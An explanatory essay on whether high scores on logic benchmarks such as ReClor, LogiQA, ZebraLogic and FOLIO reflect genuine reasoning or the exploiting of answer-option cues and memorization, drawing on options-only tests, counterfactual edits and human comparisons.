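# Do high scores on hard logic benchmarks show reasoning or pattern-matching to answer formats?

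## What do logical reasoning benchmarks ask, and how high are the scores?

A logical reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions that tests how well a language model can work out what follows from a piece of text. A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Researchers take some questions from exams for people, such as the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) used by law schools in the United States. They generate others with software, or write them by hand and check the answers using formal logic.

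Scores on these tests have risen quickly. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reported that the best model tested got 35% of its questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 80% on all seven existing logic benchmarks it was tested on, and 100% on two of them.

People disagree about what such scores mean. A model might reach the right answers by working through the logic, or it might have learned patterns in how people write tests that let it choose well without making the inference the question is meant to test.

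### A sample question

The following question imitates the logical reasoning section of the LSAT.

> Last spring, the town of Harwick put electronic displays at its bus stops that show how many minutes remain until the next bus. Since then, complaints to the bus company about late buses have fallen by half. The buses must therefore be running closer to schedule than before.
>
> Which one of the following is an assumption on which the argument depends?
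>
> A. Every rider who is delayed by a late bus complains to the company.
> B. The times on the electronic displays are always accurate.
> C. No town can improve its bus service without electronic displays.
> D. The fall in complaints is not due entirely to riders growing more patient with late buses.
> E. Punctuality is the only thing that riders value in a bus service.

The whole question, including its options, is called an item. The opening paragraph is the passage, and the line below it is the stem. Option D is the key, meaning the answer scored as correct, and the other four options are distractors.

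One way to find the correct answer is to look for the gap between the evidence, which is about complaints, and the conclusion, which is about buses. Fewer complaints point to fewer late buses only if riders still complain about lateness roughly as readily as before, and a display that counts down the minutes might make a long wait easier to bear. If D is false, the whole fall in complaints comes from riders' patience and isn't evidence about the buses, so the argument depends on D. It doesn't depend on option A, because if some delayed riders never complain, a halving of complaints among the others is still evidence. A is the most tempting wrong answer because it would help the argument if it were true.

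A test-taker can also find the key without reading about the buses. Options A, B, C and E contain the words "every", "always", "no" and "only", while option D begins with "at least some". Sweeping claims are easier to refute than cautious ones, so correct answers to this kind of question tend to be cautious, and someone who has noticed this will pick D. This is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the key without the inference the item is meant to test. A shortcut can raise a score even if it doesn't always work. D is also the longest option, and length is a faint cue in real exam questions too. In *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a collection of such questions, keys were on average about 6% longer than distractors.

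### Exam questions

What counts as logic varies a good deal across benchmarks. *SAT-RL* (2026), a paper on training models using logic solvers, sorts the benchmarks into reading-comprehension questions, tests of formal validity, and puzzles whose solutions a program can check.

Exam questions make up most of the reading-comprehension group. A single LSAT is a small sample, and the April 2025 test that Ku (2026) gave to eight models in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* has 77 five-option items, 50 of them in logical reasoning. ReClor is larger, with 6,138 items, over 90% of them from real LSAT papers and from the GMAT, an admission test for business schools. To stay within fair-use law, Yu and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each item, leaving four. That makes ReClor a little easier than its sources, since the deleted option will sometimes be the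 most tempting wrong answer.

Most ReClor items are about criticising arguments. The most common types ask for a flaw in the reasoning (11.7% of the test set), a necessary assumption, as in the bus question (11.4%), or a fact that would weaken the argument (11.3%). Only 4.6% ask what follows logically from a set of premises. In one item, drivers who always use headlights where they are optional in good visibility have fewer collisions, yet making headlights compulsory doesn't reduce collisions overall. The correct explanation is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law doesn't require it. To see why that works, a reader has to know that careful drivers crash less, which the passage doesn't mention.

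LogiQA's questions are closer to deduction. Liu and colleagues took 8,678 four-option questions from China's national civil service exam and had them translated into English. In one question, the premise is that no textile workers live in dormitory A, and the conclusion is that some people in workshop B don't live there. The missing premise is that some textile workers work in workshop B. Three graduate students averaged 86% on a sample of the questions.

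Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspected that exam questions measure general good sense about arguments rather than logic. In *DivLogicEval*, they told GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to answer "without performing any logical reasoning". Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on a later version of LogiQA. On their own benchmark, which they built from propositional logic and filled with unrelated everyday sentences, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 28.6%. These are small changes on test sets of 900 to 1,470 items, and chance could account for any one of them. The researchers also acknowledge that an instruction can't switch off an ability. The experiment is suggestive at best, though the headlights item illustrates the same point.

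### Generated puzzles and annotated inferences

Puzzles avoid the problem of background knowledge by stating every fact needed to solve them. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 generated logic-grid puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house and what each person drinks, does for a hobby, and so on. The software fills in a grid at random and lists the clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, using a solver program to check that the remaining clues still allow only one solution.

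A small example has three houses in a row and six clues:

- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so milk can't be in the first house. It isn't in the second either, so Eric is in the third house and the cook is in the second. Arnold isn't in the first house, so he is the cook, and Peter lives in the first. Peter drinks tea, the only drink left. The photographer can't live in the first house, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener. A model gets credit only if it fills in every cell of the grid correctly.

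*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,100 puzzles built from Boolean satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. A language model turned each formula into a story. In a short example, Carol performs in rock; either Carol does not perform in rock or Bob performs in jazz; either Bob does not perform in jazz or Alice does; and Alice does not perform in jazz. These conditions can't all hold, because Carol performing in rock means Bob must perform in jazz, which means Alice must too, and the last condition rules that out. The real puzzles are longer, with about 20 conditions on average.

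*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2022) lies between the exams and the puzzles. People trained in logic wrote short sets of premises in ordinary English, along with conclusions to label True, False or Unknown. In one set, there are six types of wild turkey, including the Ocellated, and Tom is a wild turkey that belongs to none of the other five. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is therefore True. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown because Joey does not appear in the premises. The writers also translated each sentence into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", so that a program could check the labels.

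The text in ZebraLogic and SATBench is generated from a formal structure, so each sentence maps back onto one constraint. For ReClor, LogiQA and most of FOLIO, a person wrote the text first. As Zhang and colleagues point out, deciding how to formalise a text is part of the reasoning, and the ZebraLogic and SATBench puzzles largely remove that step.

### Chance and chain of thought

Interpreting a score requires knowing how well guessing would do. Random guessing gets 20% of five-option items right, 25% of four-option items, a third of FOLIO and half of SATBench. Answering "True" to everything in FOLIO's test set would do slightly better, at 38.5%, because that is the most common label. Guessing gains almost nothing on ZebraLogic, because a grid of three houses and three attributes can be filled in 216 ways, and the largest grids in about 10<sup>17</sup>.

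The average can also hide guessing. On SATBench's hardest puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on 81.1% of those that had a solution but only 18.9% of those that had none, an average of 50%. A program that answered "satisfiable" 81% of the time without reading the puzzles would score about the same on both kinds.

Much of the progress since then has come with models that write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before their answer. At first, users had to ask for a chain of thought in the prompt. Asking for one raised GPT-4's score on FOLIO from 64.2% to 68.9%, while students who knew first-order logic scored 96%.

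A reasoning model is one trained to write such steps without being asked. Developers do this mainly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever it did on the successful attempts. According to Ku, rewarding correct final answers was enough to give a model habits such as backtracking and questioning its own steps. This reward would equally strengthen a shortcut that led to right answers.

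On ZebraLogic, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview wrote about 5,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle before answering and reached 71.4% accuracy. GPT-4o wrote about 540 and reached 31.7%. The models also differ in other ways, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

### Where the scores stand

Zhang and colleagues compared three models from the summer of 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol and two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered the same 200 questions from each benchmark at its highest reasoning setting. Missing or unreadable answers counted as wrong. Besides the benchmarks described above, the researchers used TruthQuest, a set of puzzles about truth-tellers and liars; LogicBench, which tests rules of inference in single steps; and Multi-LogiEval, which tests them over multiple steps.

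| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | GLM-5.3 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Gap between best and worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 98.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 1.5 |
| SATBench | 98.0 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 1.0 |
| TruthQuest | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| FOLIO | 84.5 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 1.5 |
| LogicBench | 77.5 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 9.5 |
| Multi-LogiEval | 69.0 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 12.0 |
| DivLogicEval | 79.5 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 3.0 |

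Scores on ZebraLogic rose quickly. In early 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 81.0% of the puzzles but only 42.5% of the largest ones. Lin and colleagues interpreted the decline with size as a sign of "inherent constraints" in the reasoning of models at the time. Eighteen months later, the weakest of the three models in the table solved 197 of 200 puzzles.

The table includes no exam questions, but models' scores on those were also close together. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested seven reasoning models on 6,235 exam items, and the overall scores were all between 78.7% and 81.4%. Every model scored above 81% on four-option questions about arguments, compared with 85.2% for human test-takers, and the researchers concluded that this format was becoming less useful for distinguishing models. Ku has since reported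 a perfect score on the LSAT itself.

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models all score about the same on it, so it can no longer rank them. The 1.5-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro on ZebraLogic comes from three of the 200 puzzles, all of which GPT-5.6 Sol solved and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed. If the two models were equally good, each of these misses would be equally likely to come from either model, and all three would come from the same model one time in four. That is far too often to conclude that one model is better. FOLIO is also saturated, although its scores stop near 85%, probably in part because some of its labels are wrong.

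Models with similar total scores can still differ widely on harder problems or on one type of question. Zhang and colleagues also had AI agents rewrite undergraduates' logic problems to make them harder, and the same three models' scores on the resulting set spanned 32 points. On the exam collection, total scores were less than three points apart, but accuracy on syllogisms ranged from 51.9% to 73.5%.

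Saturated scores also don't show how the models get their answers, because they depend only on the final answers. Someone who found the gap in the bus argument and someone who looked for the most cautious option would both get the point. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' written reasoning on SATBench. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model they tested, correctly said that a solution existed for 95.0% of the solvable puzzles, but its reasoning contained a valid solution for only 73.2%. People who rechecked a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with 93% of them, and its usual mistake was to reject sound reasoning. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than 22 points, but mistakes at that rate would not account for all of it.

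ZebraLogic has no answer options to compare and gives no credit for a partly solved grid, so a near-perfect score there rules out the kind of shortcut that works on the bus question. The models may still have learned a routine for this one type of puzzle by practicing on many similar grids.

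## What would show that a model reasons and does not match patterns?

Someone who says a model "reasons" on a logic test may mean that it will also do well on other problems with the same logical form (the prediction claim), that it inferred its answers from the premises (the process claim), or that it works through such problems as people do (the likeness claim). A score can support one of these claims without supporting the others. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of the interpretation of a score, not of the test, so anyone who cites a score has to say what they are inferring from it.

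### Evidence for each claim

The prediction claim is the easiest to check, because researchers can give the model new problems of the same form. A model that finds the gap in the bus argument should also find the same gap in an argument that crime must have fallen because fewer people reported crimes. A stricter version requires the model to give the same answer after any change of wording or content that doesn't affect the logic.

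Good results on other benchmarks are weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks from different capability categories, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks from the same category. A high score on a logic test therefore predicts that a model is good at many things, but it may be little evidence of skill at logic in particular.

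Whether a model reasons depends on how it produces its answer, and different processes can produce the same answer. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle in which [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8]. Given [5, 6], a model might double each number or fit a complicated polynomial to the examples. Both methods give [10, 12], but only doubling is the intended rule.

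A model can write down steps that had no effect on its answer, so its chain of thought doesn't reliably show how it reached that answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote on math questions had "minimal causal impact" on the answers. Better evidence comes from changing a premise, or altering part of the model, and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

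Part of the dispute about process is over what "reasoning" means, and no test score could settle that part. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) argues that a language model only turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, so output resembling reasoning reflects statistical regularities and not logical mechanisms. But a program that solved puzzles by explicit logic and printed its solutions one word at a time would fit the same description. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues instead that simulating a human reasoning process can itself be a valid form of reasoning.

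Testing the claim that a model reasons like people requires comparing it with people, including their mistakes. People sometimes reject inferences that are valid in formal logic. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) includes this example: 2 + 2 is not 5, so if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is outside. The inference is valid in standard logic, where an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, but it isn't acceptable in everyday conversation. A model that accepted it would be correct on a logic test but would differ from most people.

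A model can also be competent without being humanlike. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition different from the one people use. They argue that this model can add, whereas one that looks up memorized sums can't, because it would fail on new ones. On this view, competence depends on how generally the method works. Similarity to human thinking still matters to anyone who wants to interpret a model's exam score as they would a person's, because that interpretation relies on background knowledge about how people think.

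### From cues to scores

The sceptical argument about multiple-choice tests has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Cues in the options predict the key.
2. Models can use those cues.
3. Therefore, models' high scores reflect the cues and not reasoning.

The first premise is true of many tests, though the cues differ in strength. The cautious wording of option D reveals the answer to the bus question, but the 6% difference in length between right and wrong options in ReClor would help very little.

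The usual evidence for the second premise is options-only accuracy, the share of items that a model gets right when it sees the options but not the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models this way on three benchmarks of general and academic knowledge. All 12 models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

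Some of that success came from inferring the missing question rather than from shallow cues. The researchers read 180 of the models' written explanations on ARC and found that models often tried to do this. When a model answered correctly, its guess at the question matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly. For this reason, *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed test items, flags a shortcut only if models can answer from the options alone and the question they infer doesn't match the real one.

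A model that can use a cue may not be using it when it sees the whole item, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if both of the argument's premises are true. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa, an early language model. The model had to decide whether one sentence (the premise) supports a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A version trained on the hypotheses alone got 70% right, and one trained on both sentences got 91%. On those figures, cues in the hypotheses could explain anywhere from none to about three-quarters of the second model's correct answers.

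The researchers then took 300 items that were likely to contain cues and edited the premises so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," the original premise had her walking the ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The edited premise put her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara. Any cue in the hypothesis now pointed to the wrong label, yet the full model was right on about 73% of the edited items. It did worst, at 42%, on items edited from "neither" to "supports". The model was mostly using the premise, although the cues may still have misled it on some items.

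Despite this result, other models may still rely on cues in one part of an item. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and datasets and found that this reliance depends on the task and the dataset. A low options-only score also doesn't rule out cues in a benchmark, because some cues require both parts of the item. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a classifier given the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise solved 15% of the items that it couldn't solve from the hypothesis alone.

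The sceptic needs an estimate of how much of the score the cues explain. One way to get it is to remove a cue, leave everything else alone and compare accuracy. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of medical questions with images, did this for several cues, including correct answers that were noticeably longer or more specific than the distractors (306 pairs of items) and distractors that words such as "always" and "never" made implausible (101 pairs). Each model answered both versions of an item 20 times. The bus question could be tested the same way by rewriting its distractors without their sweeping words. If accuracy over many such items fell from 95% to 90%, the cue would account for about five points, and a sceptic would need another explanation for the remaining 90%.

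### From high scores to reasoning

Models now get nearly every item right on some tests. The opposite argument is that only reasoning could produce such a score, so the models reason.

High accuracy rules out some explanations other than reasoning. A cue that identifies the correct answer on half the items can't produce a score of 98% by itself. But several cues together might do much better than one, and the model's training data may have included the test items or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. High accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of reasoning when the problems are new and have no answer options.

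In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in geometry, so it can't have recalled a published solution. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models still mostly do what he calls "approximate retrieval". In his view, they combine steps that resemble ones in their training data, and most of the time they probably don't learn the underlying algorithm. A model could solve new problems this way, so his view has to be tested differently, for example by checking whether a model fails when a familiar kind of problem needs many more steps.

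Farajtabar and colleagues (2025) reported such a failure in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They made puzzles harder without changing their logical structure, and the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed beyond a certain level of difficulty. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the cause was a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. The near-perfect scores on ZebraLogic are consistent with his account, since the best models of early 2025 failed on its large grids, but ZebraLogic uses a different kind of puzzle.

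Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested, just as a student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves. In one dispute they discuss, models did badly on letter analogies when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Other researchers replied that the scrambled version required counting, which the models were bad at, so the failure was poor evidence about their ability to solve analogies.

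### Four hard cases

Some ways of answering are difficult to classify as either reasoning or pattern-matching.

Eliminating options can be reasoning or a shortcut. A test-taker can reject option A in the bus question by checking that the argument still works if A is false. That is inference from the passage, and rejecting all four distractors this way is a sound way to find the correct answer. Rejecting A because it contains the word "every" is a shortcut. Rejecting an option because it is factually false can be either, depending on the test. One model tested by Balepur and colleagues dismissed an option because "Spiders eat insects, not grass". That is the knowledge a science item is meant to test, but using it is a shortcut on a test of what follows from given premises, because a false statement can follow validly from false premises.

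Checking each answer option against the conditions is inference, but what it shows depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose the small house puzzle had asked whether Arnold, Eric or Peter lives in the first house. The clues rule out Arnold and Eric, which leaves Peter. Each step uses the clues, so the process claim is true. But the solver only had to check three names, not fill in the grid. The score is therefore a fair measure of how well a model checks proposed answers, but the options make the test too easy if it is meant to measure how well a model finds them. Researchers can measure how much the options help by asking the same questions without them.

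It is harder to judge whether recognising a familiar argument form counts as reasoning. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) compares a language model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can match a new problem in the same format, and denies that this amounts to understanding. But people trained in logic also recognise forms, and much of their training teaches them to do so. The bus question has a common form, in which fewer reports of a problem are taken to mean that there is less of it. Going straight to option D is inference if the solver has noticed that the passage has this form, but a shortcut if the topic and phrasing alone prompted the choice. To distinguish the two, a tester could replace the complaints with satellite records showing half as many late arrivals. Riders' patience would no longer matter, so a solver who still chose D would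 be responding to how the question looked.

Recalling the answer to an item seen before is not inference. It also doesn't show how the model will do on new items, and it can make the model do worse on them. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so Friday is just the day he arrived.

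Nine models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The researchers also gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it, to test for memorization. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so reasoning models might do better.

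### Do people match patterns too?

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue that irrelevant details cause people and models to make the same kind of errors, for similar reasons. This challenges a common assumption in the debate, that such errors show a lack of reasoning. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday cause and effect, each with two possible answers, and gave them to 142 people and 46 models. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether the painting is now north or south of him. It is still north, because turning around makes no difference.

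People averaged 71%, where guessing would get 50%. They did better when the object was a distant city than when it was a painting, though the logic is the same. The details mattered even more in a follow-up. People were told that coffee is on a table and Ali turns on the stove, then asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. 79% correctly said colder. When the coffee was replaced with a stew, fewer than 1% did. A separate group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so carelessness doesn't explain every mistake.

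Many of the questions that were hard for people were also hard for models. Google's Gemma 4 12B matched people best, with a correlation of 0.89 between its accuracy and theirs across types of question. Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the model's attention heads, components that carry information between words. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as "painting" or "mountain", and others to the relation that determined the answer, such as "north" or "south". Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's. Switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models' answers are humanlike because of pattern-matching.

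This is good evidence about Gemma and weaker evidence about people, whose mechanisms the researchers couldn't examine. Some of the human errors may have a more ordinary explanation, since stews are usually on stoves and a reader may assume that a story mentions the stove because it is heating the food. The strongest models also fit the pattern less well. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 90%, and GPT-5.2, which scored 87%, answered less like people because they avoided many human mistakes.

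The riddle experiment counts against the idea that people and models generally fail in the same way. Fascendini and colleagues also gave their questions to 100 people, who got 50.5% of the original riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones, whereas the models did better on the originals. People tended to take the questions literally even when there was a trick, while models tended to look for a trick even when there was none. It is less clear that people and models think differently, because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had memorized many of them. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer "the horse" too quickly.

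### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how accuracy should change under the main tests if a model relied entirely on reasoning, on shortcuts in the options, or on recall. Real models may combine them. In the free-text format, the model answers the question without seeing any options. In none-of-the-above replacement, the tester replaces the correct option with "no other option is correct". The most informative test is changing a premise so that a different option becomes correct, because only a model that reasons should switch to the new correct option.

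| Test | Reasoning from the premises | Shortcuts in the options | Recall of a seen item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options without the question | Near chance, unless the options reveal the question | Well above chance | Above chance if the options bring back the item |
| Free-text format | Small fall, as there are no options to check | Large fall | Little change if the model remembers the answer's wording |
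| Options in a new order | No change | No change, unless the cue is position | A fall if the model remembers only the letter |
| None-of-the-above replacement | Picks the replacement | Often picks a distractor | A fall, unless the model notices that the remembered answer is missing |
| Passage reworded, same answer | No change | No change | A fall that grows with the amount of rewording |
| Premise changed, different answer | Picks the new key | Picks the old key | Picks the old key |
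| New problem of the same form | No change | No change if the new options contain the same cues | Large fall |

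## Can models pick the right answer without seeing the question?

People can often beat chance on a multiple-choice test even when part of it is missing. In 1990, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* reported that undergraduates scored well above chance on reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, without seeing the passages. It concluded that the questions measured something other than reading comprehension to a substantial degree. But students with higher verbal SAT scores tended to do better without the passages, so good readers may have been better at working out what the passages said.

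The options-only test gives a language model the answer options without the question or the passage. If a model reliably beats chance, the options must contain some information about which one is correct, but the score doesn't show what that information is.

### What the options give away

Some cues lie within a single option, such as its length, cautious wording or individual words. Length and cautious wording both favour option D in the bus question. In ReClor's training set, Yu and colleagues found that options containing "motive" were correct 65% of the time and options containing "thereby" 56% of the time, compared with 25% of options overall. But each word appeared only about 25 times, and these were among the most extreme cases in a large vocabulary, so chance probably explains part of the pattern.

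Other cues appear only when the options are compared. Balepur and colleagues tested a science question about what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which couldn't see the question, correctly picked the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

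Test-takers can also infer the question from the options. The options in the bus item mention late buses, electronic displays and "the fall in complaints". A test-taker could guess from these that the missing passage infers better punctuality from fewer complaints, and then see that this argument depends on D. They would be making the inference the item is meant to test, but about a passage they had to reconstruct.

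### Correcting for the number of options

Raw scores are hard to compare across tests, because random guessing gets 25% with four options and only 10% with ten. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, put options-only results on a common scale. For a test with *k* options per item:

corrected score = (*k* × accuracy − 1) / (*k* − 1)

A corrected score of 0 means chance accuracy, and 1 means every item is right. A model that gets 40% on a four-option test has a corrected score of (4 × 0.40 − 1) / 3 = 0.2. On a ten-option test, it would need only 28% for the same score, since (10 × 0.28 − 1) / 9 = 0.2. A model would get these accuracies if it knew the answers to a fifth of the items and guessed at random on the rest. Getting 40% on the ten-option test would be more impressive, with a corrected score of 0.33.

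### The two halves of ReClor

Yu and colleagues used an options-only test to split ReClor when they released it in 2020. They trained five early language models on items with the passage and stem removed, then tested them on 1,000 new items in the same form. The models averaged between 41.7% and 43.2%, or 0.22 to 0.24 on the corrected scale. The researchers did this four times for each model with different random seeds, which change the random choices made during training. The 440 items that at least one model got right all four times became the EASY set, and the other 560 became the HARD set.

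The four runs were meant to exclude lucky guesses. A model guessing at random would get an item right four times in a row only 0.39% of the time. That figure assumes the runs are independent, but four copies of a model trained on the same data will tend to share the same preferences. Even a preference unrelated to the correct answer will match it on about a quarter of items, so some items are probably in the EASY set by luck. The HARD set contains the items on which the models' preferences tended to point to a wrong option.

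The table shows how the larger version of RoBERTa did on each half, along with a group of graduate students.

| Test-taker | Material shown | EASY (%) | HARD (%) | All items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Options only | 69.5 | 22.5 | 43.2 |
| RoBERTa | Stem and options | 72.0 | 25.2 | 45.8 |
| RoBERTa | Whole item | 75.5 | 40.0 | 55.6 |
| RoBERTa with extra training on school reading tests | Whole item | 78.9 | 54.3 | 65.1 |
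| Graduate students | Whole item | 57.1 | 67.2 | 63.0 |

Even when it saw the whole item, RoBERTa scored 35 points higher on the EASY half than on the HARD half. Some other models had a larger gap, and the first GPT model scored 73.0% on the EASY half and 23.8% on the HARD half. Yu and colleagues concluded that the models were good at exploiting biases in the options but far from real logical reasoning. The students scored 10 points lower on the EASY half than on the HARD half, but they answered only 100 items between them, so that difference could easily be chance.

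The same figures show that RoBERTa made some use of the passage. Adding the passage raised accuracy on the HARD half by about 15 points, and the extra training added another 14. Both changes had much smaller effects on the EASY half. The stem made little difference by itself, probably because many items share a stem such as "Which one of the following is an assumption required by the argument?"

The best models can no longer show a gap that large if they do as well on ReClor as on the LSAT. In Ku's study, the leading models got about 98% of items right on a set of LSAT practice tests. A model with that accuracy on ReClor would miss about 20 of the 1,000 test items, and even if all of those were in the HARD half, it would still score about 96% there.

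It is less clear how well current models could do on a logic exam from the options alone. Ku varied the prompt, the order of the options, the number of answers sampled and the use of reasoning, and also trained a model to score reasoning steps, but never hid the question. Recent options-only studies have used tests of science, general knowledge and common sense instead of ReClor, LogiQA or the LSAT, so their results may not carry over to logic exams. ReClor's options average about 21 words, compared with 4 in ARC, the set of grade-school science questions. The longer options could give a model many more clues about the hidden text, but professional test writers may be better at avoiding obvious cues.

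### Does reasoning help without the question?

If reasoning models score high by exploiting the answer options, reasoning should help them even when the question is hidden. Balepur and colleagues tested this on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU (57 academic subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge). They ran 12 models on each benchmark with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 36 model-benchmark pairs.

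When models saw the whole item, reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of the 36 combinations according to the paper's introduction, or 25 according to its results section. When they saw only the options, it improved accuracy in 15. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high made it write more but increased its options-only accuracy only slightly. Reasoning therefore seems to help mostly when the model can see the question.

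Some models may have relied on the answer options. When they answered without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Cohere's Command R scored almost as well on SuperGPQA with the question hidden as with it shown, so cues in the options could account for nearly all of their success. The gap between the two scores widened noticeably when these models reasoned.

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found a larger difference between reasoning models and others. When shown only the answer options, the worst reasoning model did better than the best non-reasoning model. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B did best, at 13 points above chance. If every item had four options, that would be a corrected score of 0.17.

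Balepur and colleagues compared each model with itself, which better isolates the effect of reasoning on a given item, whereas Raman and colleagues compared models that also differed in age, size and training. Both results could be right if the training that produces reasoning models makes them better at using the answer options, but writing more steps on any one item adds little.

Benchmark designers have tried to make guessing harder by adding more and better distractors. MMLU-Pro, for example, revises MMLU by giving each item ten options instead of four and removing many of the easy questions. Raman and colleagues found that most models got less from the options on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even on the corrected scale, though two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro. But non-reasoning models still had corrected scores of about 0.05 to 0.10 on MMLU-Pro, equivalent to 14.5% to 19% accuracy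 where chance is 10%. Reasoning models got more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models got from MMLU's.

Adding "no other option is correct" to the options was more effective. It replaced the correct answer in one item out of *k* and a wrong answer in the rest. When models saw only the options, their scores on most benchmarks fell much closer to chance, but they still scored well above chance on ARC and two commonsense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA. Reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning suggested that they often took the test for a trick question.

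### How models choose

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) studied how models succeed without the question. They gave four open models, including Meta's LLaMA-2, only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. The models significantly beat always choosing the most common answer letter in 11 of 12 cases. LLaMA-2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, or 0.45 on the corrected scale. Only HellaSwag had correct answers written by people and wrong answers written by a model, so differences in style may have revealed which answer was correct.

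One possible explanation was that the models had memorized the test. To check, the researchers showed them the question with four copies of the correct answer, with four blank options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the letter of the correct answer could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. Memorized letters are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model could still have remembered the wording of a correct option.

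Next, the researchers had models judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests they were comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one option at a time, so cues within single options may have been enough.

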